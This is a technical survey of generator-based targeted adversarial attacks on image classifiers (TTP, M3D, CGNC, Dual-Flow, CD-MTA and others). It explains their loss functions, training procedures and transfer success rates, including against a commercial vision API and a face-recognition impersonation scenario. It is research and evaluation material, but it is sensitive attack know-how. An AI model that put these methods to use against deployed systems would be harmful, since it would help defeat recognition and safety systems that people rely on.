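TTP makes an altered copy of every source image by randomly rotating it, cropping and resizing it, flipping it, changing its colours or converting it to greyscale. The generator also perturbs this copy, within the same budget measured from the copy. A second two-way KL term, $L^{aug}$, compares the result with real, unaltered photographs of the target class.

Naseer and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that an unknown model may process the target's features differently, so the generator should learn features that survive transformation. This doesn't quite match the procedure, which alters the image before the generator sees it and so never rotates or crops the perturbation itself. The more direct effect is that the generator has to learn to add the target's patterns to a wider range of inputs.

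The last term, the neighbourhood similarity loss $L^{sim}$, compares the similarities among perturbed images with those among real target photographs. TTP computes the cosine similarity between the surrogate's output for each perturbed image $i$ and its output for each perturbed augmented copy $j$ in the batch. It does the same among the target photographs, then applies a softmax to each row of both sets of similarities to get probabilities. The loss is the sum of the KL divergences between matching rows, taken in both directions.

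In a batch of two, a real fire-engine photograph has a similarity of 1 with itself and, say, 0.8 with a second fire engine, so its row becomes 0.55 and 0.45. The perturbed dog has a similarity of 0.9 with its own perturbed copy and 0.2 with that of a perturbed bus, so its row becomes 0.67 and 0.33. To match the two rows, the generator has to make the perturbed dog and perturbed bus look about as alike to the surrogate as two fire engines do. The signal is weak, though, because cosines lie between −1 and 1 and the formula doesn't scale them up, so no entry in a row can be more than about 7.4 times another.

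The generator minimises $L + L^{aug} + L^{sim}$. Naseer and colleagues trained a separate generator for each target class, whereas other methods train one generator for many classes. Each generator trained on 50,000 random ImageNet images for 20 epochs, with 1,300 photographs of its target class and a perturbation budget of 16. Training one generator therefore sends about two million perturbed images through the surrogate, counting the augmented copies. Naseer and colleagues stress that TTP needs no labels, but the attacker still has to collect pictures of the target class.

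### How far TTP transfers

The main test used ten target classes, among them great grey owl, hippopotamus, fire engine and street sign. For each target, Naseer and colleagues perturbed all 49,950 ImageNet validation images from the other classes. The table shows average success rates with VGG19-BN as the surrogate. DIM is an iterative attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step.

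| Attack | VGG19-BN (surrogate) | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 99.38% | 3.10% | 2.08% | 1.02% |
| GAP | 98.23% | 16.19% | 15.83% | 5.89% |
| CDA | 98.30% | 16.26% | 16.22% | 5.73% |
| TTP, trained on paintings | 97.38% | 45.53% | 42.90% | 26.72% |
| TTP, trained on ImageNet | 98.54% | 45.77% | 45.87% | 27.18% |
| TTP, four VGG surrogates | 97.34% | 71.41% | 71.68% | 50.78% |

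CDA's relativistic loss helped in untargeted attacks but adds almost nothing over GAP in these targeted attacks. DIM's figures probably understate what an iterative attack can do, because Zhao, Liu and Larson argue that researchers usually stop targeted attacks after 20 steps or fewer, long before they converge.

TTP performs almost as well when its generators are trained on paintings instead of ImageNet images. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, the painting-trained generators did slightly better, at 84.76% against 81.64%. However, only the source images came from outside ImageNet. The surrogate and victim were both trained on ImageNet, and the photographs of the target class came from it too.

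TTP's lead over CDA depends heavily on the surrogate. With DenseNet-121 as the victim, TTP nearly triples CDA's success rate when the surrogate is VGG19-BN. When the surrogate is ResNet-50, CDA already reaches 73.57% and TTP adds about eight points. The lead also depends on the target classes. When Naseer and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 experiment with 100 target classes instead of ten, TTP's rate on DenseNet-121 fell to 77.48% and CDA's to 60.34%, which widened the gap to about 17 points. Ten classes may be too few to rank targeted attacks reliably, especially since success rates vary so much between classes. On VGG-16, TTP trained against ResNet-50 succeeded on 94.9% of images when the target was hippopotamus and 56.7% when it was great grey owl.

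Adding surrogates from the same family helps a lot, as the last row of the table shows. The raw outputs may partly explain why. With "snowmobile" as the target, the generator trained against DenseNet-121 drew mostly the vehicle's blades, while the one trained against DenseNet-169 drew the pine trees in the background. Both are features of snowmobile photographs, but a victim model may depend on only one. Training against several DenseNets encourages the generator to draw both.

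### Which parts of TTP matter

Naseer and colleagues ran their ablation with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a difficult victim, a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet images restyled to look like artworks. With the KL loss alone, the success rate was more than double that of GAP and CDA. Adding the blur raised it further, augmentation raised it significantly, and the neighbourhood loss raised it again. A TTP generator trained for one epoch outperformed GAP and CDA generators trained for 20.

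The appendix gives numbers for augmentation on this victim and on an ordinary VGG-16:

| Training of TTP | VGG-16 | VGG-16 trained on repainted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 63.5% | 17.8% |
| ResNet-50, with augmentation | 78.8% | 30.3% |
| Four ResNets, with augmentation | 89.1% | 53.6% |

The neighbourhood loss needs augmented copies, so the first row presumably lacks that term too. If so, the 15-point gain on the ordinary VGG-16 comes from augmentation and the neighbourhood loss together. The gain also varied widely between target classes. Augmentation raised the rate for hippopotamus from 43.9% to 94.9% but barely changed it for great grey owl (56.5% to 56.7%) and parachute (89.4% to 89.8%).

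The KL loss only compares outputs, so the surrogate doesn't need to produce class scores. Naseer and colleagues also trained TTP against MoCo, a self-supervised network, by treating its feature vector as class scores and applying the same softmax. They report that these generators transferred better than GAP and CDA generators trained against classifiers that had learned from labelled data. An attacker therefore doesn't need a surrogate trained with labels, but still needs images of the target class.

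### M3D's bound on the victim's error

TTP adds same-family surrogates because that works in practice. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (Zhao, Chu and colleagues, 2022) instead starts from a bound on how badly a targeted attack can fail on an unseen model.

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all classifiers that perform well on the task, and assume that it contains both the surrogate $h_s$ and the victim $h_b$. Let $f_t$ be a function that assigns every image to the target class. $\mathcal{E}(h, h')$ measures how much two classifiers differ on the perturbed images, so $\mathcal{E}(h_b, f_t)$ is the attack's error on the victim. A hat marks an estimate from a finite sample of images. The theorem then states that, with probability $1-\delta$,

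$$\mathcal{E}(h_b, f_t) \le \hat{\mathcal{E}}(h_s, f_t) + \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \hat{\mathcal{E}}(h, h') + \Omega$$

The error on the victim model is at most the error on the surrogate model, plus the largest disagreement between any two good classifiers, plus a correction $\Omega$ for using a sample. The paper treats $\Omega$ as minor.

Before the correction, the proof bounds how often the attack misses its target class on the victim. Suppose the attack misses the target for 5 of 100 images on the surrogate, and the victim and surrogate disagree on 30. By the triangle inequality, the attack then misses for at most 35 images on the victim, because it can only miss where it missed on the surrogate or where the two models disagree. The attacker doesn't know the victim and so can't measure the 30, which the proof replaces with the largest disagreement between any two members of $\mathcal{H}$.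 The resulting bound no longer depends on the particular victim, and the attacker can at least try to reduce it.

However, the largest disagreement can be huge, because membership of $\mathcal{H}$ depends on accuracy on the task's ordinary images and does not limit what a classifier does with perturbed ones. For example, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale still classifies 72.05% of clean ImageNet images correctly, against 76.15% for an ordinary ResNet-50. M3D makes its ResNet-50 surrogate predict the target class on 98.33% of images, but the robust network does so on only 0.85%. If both belong to $\mathcal{H}$, they disagree on at least 97% of the perturbed images. The bound then holds but is too loose to be useful, because it allows the attack to fail on practically every image.

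The theorem is informative only if the victim behaves much like the surrogate on perturbed images, which is close to assuming that the attack transfers. It also assumes that both models have the same classes, so it does not cover transfer to models that classify birds or X-rays. The correction may be large too, since in bounds of this kind it usually grows with the complexity of the classifiers, and deep networks are very complex. The bound is best read as a reason to reduce disagreement between models, not as a guarantee of transfer.

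### Two surrogates that learn to disagree

To turn the bound into an algorithm, Zhao, Chu and colleagues stand in for the whole set $\mathcal{H}$ with two surrogates, $D_1$ and $D_2$. Both have the same architecture and start from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Unlike the surrogates in GAP, CDA and TTP, they keep changing while the generator trains. Three losses pull on the system:

$$L_d = \text{mean of } \|D_1(G(x)) - D_2(G(x))\|_1$$

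$$L_a = \mathrm{CE}(D_1(G(x)), y^t) + \mathrm{CE}(D_2(G(x)), y^t), \qquad L_c = \mathrm{CE}(D_1(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(D_2(x), y)$$

$L_d$ is the disagreement between the surrogates on perturbed images, $L_a$ is small when both see the target class $y^t$, and $L_c$ is small when both classify clean images correctly. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Perturb a batch of images with the generator, using TTP's blurred projection.
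2. Freeze both surrogates and update the generator to lower $L_a + L_d$.
3. Freeze the generator and update both surrogates to lower $L_c - L_d$.

In step 3 the surrogates are trained to disagree as much as possible about the perturbed images. $L_c$ keeps them inside $\mathcal{H}$, because otherwise they could disagree by losing their ability to classify at all. The generator then has to find perturbed images that both surrogates still assign to the target class. If the surrogates give one perturbed image probabilities of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), their disagreement is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. It drops to zero when both are certain of the target class, which is also the outcome $L_a$ rewards. The generator's own $L_d$ term is therefore largely redundant once the attack works, and most of the pressure on the generator probably comes from the changing surrogates.

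This suggests another explanation for why M3D works. When both surrogates assign a perturbed image to the target class, they can disagree only if at least one stops classifying it as the target. Step 3 thus trains the surrogates to resist the current perturbations, somewhat like adversarial training, and the generator has to produce stronger ones. The bound doesn't help to decide between the explanations, because two networks trained by gradient steps give only a lower estimate of the largest disagreement in $\mathcal{H}$. A small $L_d$ therefore doesn't limit the victim's error.

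### M3D's results

Zhao, Chu and colleagues followed TTP's protocol with a perturbation budget of 16 and took the results for other methods from the TTP paper instead of rerunning them.

| Surrogate | Victim | CDA | TTP | M3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN | DenseNet-121 | 16.26% | 45.77% | 79.46% |
| VGG19-BN | ResNet-152 | 5.73% | 27.18% | 68.41% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG19-BN | 42.77% | 58.90% | 92.73% |
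| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 54.28% | 68.72% | 94.23% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG19-BN | 64.58% | 78.15% | 92.41% |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 73.57% | 81.64% | 94.39% |

Averaged over four victims per surrogate, M3D's targeted success rate is higher than TTP's by 36.7 points with VGG19-BN as the surrogate, 31.6 with DenseNet-121 and 14.0 with ResNet-50. The victims misclassified the two methods' images about equally often, but they assigned more of M3D's images to the chosen class.

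M3D reaches these figures with plain cross-entropy on the target class, the kind of loss that Naseer and colleagues blamed for poor transfer, and without any extra photographs of the target. It does need class labels for its training images, to compute $L_c$. The ablation, with ResNet-50 as the architecture, makes the comparison with TTP more awkward still:

| Training | Average of four ordinary victims | ResNet-50 trained on repainted images |
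|---|---|---|
| One fixed surrogate | 77.6% | 24.2% |
| Two trainable surrogates, no disagreement loss | 80.4% | 31.5% |
| Full M3D | 93.6% | 65.4% |

On the same four victims, TTP averages 79.7% and GAP 64.2%. If the first row uses plain cross-entropy, as the rest of the method does, then a simple generator with one frozen surrogate and a blurred projection comes within about two points of TTP. Some of TTP's published lead over GAP would then come from the blur and the training settings rather than from matching real images. The simple generator could trail TTP by more with a weaker surrogate such as VGG19-BN, which the ablation doesn't cover.

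The disagreement loss accounts for about 13 of the 16 points that M3D gains on ordinary victim models. The ablation doesn't separate the loss's effect on the generator from its effect on the surrogates. It also doesn't test a single surrogate that learns to resist the perturbations, which would show whether disagreement itself matters.

Zhao, Chu and colleagues also scaled up the perturbations and fed them to classifiers without the photographs. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DenseNet-121 assigned 53.73% of M3D's perturbations to the target class, compared with 33.96% of TTP's. The perturbations evidently contain something that a second network classifies as the target.

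Against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns its ten most likely labels for an image, M3D also did better than TTP on all five target classes tested. Its success rate was 24% for grey owl (TTP: 0%), 37% for goose (4%), 61% for bulldog (25%), 23% for parachute (4%) and 47% for street sign (26%). The scoring was lenient, since the target only had to appear among the ten labels, and "dog" counted as a hit for bulldog. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so the service may have labelled some source images "dog" even without a perturbation. Lenient scoring is a less likely explanation for the owl and goose results.

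An independent test by Wang and colleagues supports the ranking. They ran M3D and TTP on 1,000 images, with ResNet-50 as the source model and a budget of 16. Across the seven other standard models, success averages 61.9% for M3D and 36.6% for TTP. Both do much worse on some architectures, such as the vision transformer ViT, where M3D reaches 32.5% and TTP 8.0%. Even on ResNet-50 itself, TTP hits its target on only 71.1% of images, while its own paper reports 97.02%. The benchmark recommends newer ResNet weights than older papers used, so the TTP generator may have been tested on a different ResNet-50 from the one it was trained against. If so, retraining a network of the same architecture is enough to reduce a targeted generator's success by about a quarter.

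## Can one generator serve many target classes?

One generator can serve many target classes if it is a conditional generator, which takes a second input that specifies the target class. On a common test with eight target classes, the best conditional generators now do better than TTP, which trains a separate generator for each class. Classes that the generator never trained on are much harder to reach. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the strongest method for these classes, CD-MTA, hits the chosen class on about 28% of images when the victim models are ImageNet classifiers, and on 9% to 15% when they classify birds, cars or aircraft.

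### The cost of one generator per class

TTP needs a dedicated generator for every pair of surrogate and target class, as Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Everywhere Attack*. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes with four surrogates would take 4,000 generators. At about 7.8 million weights each, they would need only roughly 125 gigabytes of storage, but training them would take far more computation. Each generator's training passes about two million perturbed images through its surrogate, or eight billion images in total.

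MAN, a 2019 method, trained a single generator for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and gave it the index of the target class. According to Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, having so many classes severely weakened its transfer. C-GSP, from 2022, compromises by splitting the classes into subsets and training one generator for each. It uses 20 generators with 50 classes each, according to Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) in *Any Target Can be Offense*. Four surrogates would then need 80 generators, instead of 4,000 with one generator per class.

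### A label as the signal

C-GSP gives the generator a one-hot vector, a list with one number per class that is 1 for the target class and 0 for the rest. Training draws an image $x$ and a class $c$ at random and minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x + G(x,c)),\, c\big), \qquad G(x,c) = \epsilon\cdot\tanh(o)$$

where $f$ is the surrogate and $o$ is the network's raw output. The images need no labels. The tanh keeps the perturbation inside the budget without clipping. With a budget of 16, a raw output of 0.5 becomes a change of 7.4, and a raw output of 3 becomes 15.9. Under CDA's projection, a pixel past the limit contributes no gradient at all. Here it still contributes a little, although at a raw output of 3 the slope has fallen to about 1% of its maximum.

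A one-hot vector carries no information about what the class looks like. The vectors for "fire engine" and "pickup truck" are exactly as far apart as those for "fire engine" and "goose", so the generator has to learn everything about each class from the surrogate's gradients. It also can't learn anything useful about a label that never appears in training.

### A text description as the signal

Fang and colleagues replaced the label with text in their method, CGNC. CLIP's text encoder turns "a photo of a fire engine" into a vector of 512 numbers, and similar classes get similar vectors. A few trainable layers shrink this vector to 16 numbers. The generator's encoder copies these to every position of the image's feature map as 16 extra channels, and repeats this each time it reduces the resolution.

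The decoder uses the full 512-number vector through cross-attention, which matches queries from the image with keys from the text. But each class has only one text vector, so if the layer follows the formula, the attention weight is always 1 and the layer adds the same values at every image position.

CGNC gets a richer description of the target class than C-GSP does, but it is trained with the same loss, cross-entropy on the surrogate's class scores. For an attacker who cares about only a few classes, Fang and colleagues add masked fine-tuning, in which they fix the text to one class and continue training while blanking random patches of the perturbation. The blanking keeps the generator from putting the whole attack in one part of the image.

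### A two-dimensional tensor as the signal

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a single vector loses spatial detail that an image needs. C-GSP's and CGNC's perturbations for "barometer" lacked the pointer and scale markings, and those for "fig" clustered at the edges of the image. In other examples, hiding the buttons on a trench coat made a classifier label it a lab coat, and adding more patches of a sea lion to an image raised the probability of "sea lion". They conclude that a perturbation needs complete target features and many of them, but a few images are weak evidence for a general rule.

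2D-TGAF passes the class name through parts of Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, to produce a 4-channel, 64-by-64 tensor. A convolution and a pooling step resize the tensor to match the source image's feature map, and further layers combine the two. During training, 2D-TGAF also divides the perturbation into a 3-by-3 grid of uneven blocks and blanks two at random, so that the remaining blocks have to contain enough information about the target class on their own. The loss is again cross-entropy.

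### Dual-Flow: several steps instead of one

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Flow*, replace the one-pass generator with a flow model. Such a model changes an image gradually, using a network $v$ that gives the direction and speed of change at each moment $t$. Stable Diffusion learned a flow between natural images and pure noise, and Dual-Flow uses it twice:

1. The unmodified model carries the image a quarter of the way towards noise, in six steps.
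2. A fine-tuned copy carries it back in six steps, guided by CLIP's text vector for the target class.
3. A final clip brings the result inside the perturbation budget.

The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. Each step back has length $\delta = 0.25/6$:

$$x_{t-\delta} = x_t - v(x_t, t, c)\,\delta, \qquad \hat{x}_0 = x_t - v(x_t, t, c)\,t$$

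The first formula gives the next position, and the second estimates where the path will end if the velocity stays the same. For a value of 0.60 at $t = 0.25$ and a velocity of 0.8, the next value is 0.567 and the estimated endpoint is 0.40. Training clips this estimate to the budget, feeds it to the surrogate, and updates the weights to raise the target class's probability. Training then continues from the new position, so later steps train on the states that earlier steps produce.

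With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Dual-Flow gets 70.8% of images classified as the target class, averaged over six unseen victim models. The best variant that adds random noise to reach the halfway state gets 46.0%, and one that adds noise at random moments gets as little as 14.9%. A large pretrained image model alone is evidently not enough for a strong attack.

The extra steps add computing time. Each image requires twelve passes through a network with hundreds of millions of weights, while a generator like CDA's requires one pass through a much smaller network. Chen and colleagues report no run times, but they found that success keeps rising with the number of steps back, so an attacker can accept a slower attack to succeed more often. As with an ordinary generator, the attack no longer needs the surrogate once training ends.

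### Four methods on the same eight classes

These methods were all tested on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs from a 2017 competition, with eight target classes and a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives the average targeted success rate on six unseen ImageNet classifiers. TTP needs eight generators per surrogate, and the methods in the last two rows also specialise a separate copy of their generator for each class.

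| Method | Signal for the class | Inception-v3 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | none (one generator per class) | 31.1% | 60.1% |
| C-GSP | one-hot label | 51.1% | 47.0% |
| CGNC | text vector | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| 2D-TGAF | 64×64 tensor | 68.9% | 64.3% |
| Dual-Flow | text vector, diffusion model | 74.0% | 70.8% |
| CGNC, fine-tuned | text vector, one class per copy | 70.0% | 68.8% |
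| Dual-Flow, fine-tuned | text vector, one class per copy | 76.8% | 73.2% |

CLIP's text helped less consistently than Fang and colleagues' headline gain of 21.46 points over C-GSP suggests. That gain is for one pair of networks, from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average gain is under two points, and CGNC does clearly worse than C-GSP on Inception-v4 (59.4% against 66.9%) and Inception-ResNet-v2 (48.1% against 66.6%).

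The tensor's benefit is also smaller than 2D-TGAF's lead over CGNC. In an ablation, the researchers replaced only the tensor, using CLIP's text vector instead. With Inception-v3, the average fell from 68.9% to 62.7%, still about ten points above CGNC, so most of the 16-point lead comes from the masking and the new architecture. With ResNet-152, the lead is only about six points, and the tensor accounts for roughly four of them. Removing the masking there lowers the average by a similar amount, 4.3 points.

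Sharing one network between classes still weakens the attack. Fine-tuning CGNC on one class at a time adds 17 points with Inception-v3 and 10 with ResNet-152, although some of that may come from the extra training. Dual-Flow gains only two or three points. (Chen and colleagues list 76.1% for fine-tuned Dual-Flow with ResNet-152, but that average includes the surrogate. Without it, the figure is 73.2%.) A larger network probably has more capacity to handle several classes at once.

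Dual-Flow's perturbations also contain more features of the target class than CGNC's. When the researchers rescaled perturbations made with Inception-v3 and fed them to DenseNet-121 without the photographs, DenseNet-121 assigned 70.7% of Dual-Flow's perturbations to the target class, compared with 13.1% of CGNC's.

Eight classes is a small number for methods meant to cover hundreds, so the table can't show whether the ranking would hold with 50 or 1,000 classes per generator.

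### An example image as the signal

Another way to specify a class is to show the generator a picture of it. *AIM* adds a small module to the layers of an ordinary generator. It resizes the guiding picture to match each layer's feature map $f$ and computes two maps from it with convolutions, a scale $\alpha$ and a shift $\beta$:

$$f_{\mathrm{new}} = (1+\alpha)\,f + \beta$$

If the activation at some position is 2, the scale 0.5 and the shift −1, the new activation is 2 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 2. With a shift of 3, it would be 6. Because the scale and shift can differ between positions, the guiding picture can change each part of the feature map differently. The training loss favours perturbed images that are close to the guiding picture and far from the clean image, in both the surrogate's logits and its intermediate features.

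With a perturbation budget of 16 and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, AIM hits the target on 57.5% of images, averaged over nine unseen victims, compared with 36.5% for TTP. On the three transformers among these victims, the averages are only 21.0% for AIM and 5.8% for TTP. The success rate also depends on the guiding picture. For the great grey owl, the average over all ten classifiers was 57.2% with random pictures, about 51% with pictures picked by CLIP score, and up to 65.1% with a hand-picked one. The module raises the time per image from 3.0 to 7.8 milliseconds.

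The AIM experiment used generators trained for three classes (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog). In principle, an attacker could give such a generator a picture of a fourth class, but the AIM paper reports no such test. Its results show that pictures improve attacks on classes the generators were trained for.

### Classes that were absent from training

Sun and colleagues designed GAKer to reach new classes. A frozen copy of the surrogate, without its final classification layer, turns the target picture $x_t$ into a feature vector, and small trainable layers insert this vector into every residual block of a U-Net generator. Training uses cosine distances instead of class labels:

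$$L = D\big(F(x'), F(x_t)\big) + 0.5\,D\big(F(x'-x), F(x_t)\big), \qquad D(a,b) = 1 - \cos(a,b)$$

Here $F$ is the frozen surrogate network. The first term makes the perturbed image look like the target to $F$, and the second does the same for the perturbation alone.

Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 ImageNet classes, with 325 images of each, then targeted classes outside those 200. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, GAKer succeeded on 23.1% of images against ResNet-152, 5.9% against Inception-v3 and 1.4% against the transformer ViT. C-GSP succeeded on about 0.1% against each of the three. The 14.13-point gain that the GAKer paper reports for unknown classes includes attacks on the surrogate, and the gain is about ten points when only models not used in training are counted.

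Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) object in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* that GAKer's surrogate was trained on the "unknown" classes, even though its generator was not. The surrogate learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and GAKer runs the target picture through it at attack time. If the picture shows a class the generator hasn't seen, such as a snowmobile, the generator still receives features from a network trained to distinguish snowmobiles from the other classes. The generator only has to learn how to copy surrogate features into an image.

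Their own method, CD-MTA, removes the surrogate from the attack. One trainable encoder $E$ processes both the source and the target picture. The generator then normalises the source features and rescales and shifts them position by position with values computed from the target features, much as AIM does with raw pixels. A blur and a projection enforce the budget. The loss is

$$L = 10\,\Big[1-\cos\big(f_l(x'), f_l(x_t)\big)\Big] + \Big[1-\cos\big(E(x'), E(x_t)\big)\Big]$$

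where $f_l$ is a middle layer of the surrogate with a resolution of 14 by 14. The first term does nearly all the work. Without it the attack fails, whereas dropping the second usually costs a point or two (at most 7.2, on the transformer DeiT). Attacking the logits or the last 7-by-7 layers gave worse results on new classes, much as deep layers did for BIA outside ImageNet.

Gonçalves and colleagues trained on GAKer's 200 classes and tested on the other 800, again at a budget of 16. These are average success rates over eight unseen victims:

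| Surrogate | C-GSP | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 19.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 13.8% | 28.5% |

(With VGG-19 as the surrogate, Gonçalves and colleagues list GAKer at 2.28% on ViT and 10.20% on DeiT. In Sun and colleagues' results, those figures are for CLIP and for the overall average. The table uses the published 0.51% and 2.55%.)

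CGNC's success rates on the 800 new classes are low even though CLIP can describe all of them. A meaningful description evidently isn't enough if the generator has only learned to produce perturbations for 200 classes. CD-MTA's averages hide large differences between victim models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it succeeds on 56.9% of images against ResNet-152 but only 8.9% against ViT.

The objection to GAKer also applies to CD-MTA, in a weaker form. CD-MTA's encoder was not trained on images from the 800 classes, but its training loss uses the middle layers of an ImageNet surrogate that was trained on all 1,000. A surrogate trained on only the other 200 classes would make a cleaner test.

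Gonçalves and colleagues also tested whether the generators are biased toward their training classes. They aimed 40,000 images at the 800 new classes. Among the images that the victim models misclassified, they measured the share assigned to the 200 training classes. This share was about 20% for random noise, as expected for 200 classes out of 1,000, and about 30% for CGNC and GAKer. CD-MTA's share was close to the noise level, which the researchers take as proof that CD-MTA doesn't overfit to its training classes.

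If the count included successful attacks, that could also explain the result. Suppose 30 of 100 misclassified images reach their new target class and 28% of the other 70 land in the training classes. Only about 20% of all 100 then land in the training classes, which understates the bias among the failed attacks. A more successful attack would look less biased for this reason alone, so the count should cover only the failures.

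### Classes from other datasets

A stronger test is to target classes that the surrogate doesn't have either. Gonçalves and colleagues did this on the seven datasets common in untargeted cross-domain work, using generators and surrogates that had been trained only on ImageNet. They gave each generator pictures from the evaluation sets as targets, except for CGNC, which received text. The results below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and those for birds, aircraft and cars are averages over three victims. "Random label" is the rate at which a randomly drawn label would match the target.

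| Victim's dataset | Random label | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| STL-10 | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10.0% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 19.3% |

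CGNC performs almost exactly as if it ignored the target. GAKer loses most of the success it had on the 800 ImageNet classes, which supports the objection that it depended on what the surrogate had learned about them. CD-MTA steers victim models to the target class at well above the random rate on birds, aircraft and cars, but hardly steers them at all on CIFAR-10. On STL-10 it falls below the random rate, probably because many perturbed images keep their correct label.

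About four in five attacks fail even on SVHN, which has the best of these rates. The bird, aircraft and car classifiers probably started from ImageNet weights, which may help CD-MTA as it may help BIA. Training against three surrogates at once raised CD-MTA's success rate by about five points on these datasets and ten on the unseen ImageNet classes.

The attacker also needs a picture of the target class, but it doesn't have to come from the victim's training data. Gonçalves and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where an attacker who wants to impersonate a particular user presumably has a photograph of that person.

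### Training time

On one NVIDIA 3090 graphics card, with VGG-19 as the surrogate and 200 training classes, training took about 277 hours for CGNC, 205 for GAKer and 73 for CD-MTA. CD-MTA was trained on about 3.25 million pairs of pictures, which gave about 1.6 times as many perturbed images as TTP needs for a single class. Because a CD-MTA generator can take a picture of any class as its target, covering four surrogates would require four generators and, at the same speed, about 290 hours in total. This is far less training than TTP would need for 4,000 generators, one for each class and surrogate. However, when the target class was not used in training, most images perturbed by CD-MTA are not classified as the target.

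## Do generators transfer better than per-image iterative attacks?

In 2019, perturbation generators transferred much better than attacks that optimise each image separately. Iterative attacks have improved a great deal since then, and which kind transfers better now depends on the comparison. In a large 2026 benchmark, the best untargeted generator still beats all but two of the iterative attacks built on the same surrogate when the victims are ordinary undefended classifiers. The best targeted generator ranks second, behind an iterative attack. Which kind of attack is preferable can depend on the surrogate, the perturbation budget and the number of images to attack.

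### The 2019 comparison

The early case for generators comes from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. Naseer and colleagues trained CDA generators against Inception-v3, perturbed 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs at a budget of 16, and compared the results with those of iterative attacks on the same surrogate. The strongest iterative attack was TI-DIM, which combines DIM's random resizing with Gaussian smoothing of each gradient. The table shows success rates on three undefended victim models.

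| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 35.9% | 30.6% | 30.2% | 32.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 47.1% | 46.4% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| DIM | 73.8% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 66.7% |
| TI-DIM | 75.2% | 69.2% | 59.2% | 67.9% |
| CDA, trained on ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| CDA, trained on paintings | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |

The generator trained on paintings beats TI-DIM by an average of 31.6 points. The paper reports an "absolute" gain of 46.6%, but that is the relative gain, 31.6 divided by 67.9.

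The gap would probably be smaller with a surrogate other than Inception-v3. In the same experiment, TI-DIM averaged 82.7% on the other three networks when it used Inception-ResNet-v2 as its surrogate, and 74.7% when it used ResNet-152. Naseer and colleagues didn't train generators against those two networks for this comparison. CDA also transfers unusually well from Inception-v3. When they trained it against VGG-16 instead, at a budget of 10, its fooling rate on ResNet-152 was only 48% to 58%.

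### A common test for untargeted attacks

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests generators and about a hundred other untargeted attacks on the same 1,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels, with a budget of 16/255 and, by default, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Iterative attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255 each. The benchmark measures the attack success rate on the surrogate itself, three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defended models.

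Three of the iterative attacks are much stronger than those of 2019. L2T learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. MEF searches for perturbations in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the image barely change the loss. OPS combines gradients computed through many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the problem.

The last column below is the benchmark's published average over all 13 models. The other averages are computed from its results for individual models and leave out the surrogate and the defended models.

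| Attack | Kind | 3 convolutional victims | 4 transformers | All 7 unseen victims | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | iterative | 29.3% | 12.3% | 19.6% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM | iterative | 49.6% | 22.8% | 34.3% | 38.3% |
| DIM | iterative | 64.8% | 40.5% | 50.9% | 49.6% |
| CDA | generator | 97.8% | 60.8% | 76.7% | 69.6% |
| LTP | generator | 99.0% | 78.9% | 87.5% | 75.1% |
| L2T | iterative | 93.3% | 79.6% | 85.5% | 76.4% |
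| MEF | iterative | 93.6% | 81.6% | 86.7% | 77.5% |
| OPS | iterative | 98.7% | 94.8% | 96.5% | 91.2% |

Generators still do much better than the three simple baselines at the top of the table. CDA beats DIM by 26 points on the unseen victims, close to its 2019 lead over TI-DIM. A generator is therefore still a better choice than MI-FGSM for an attacker.

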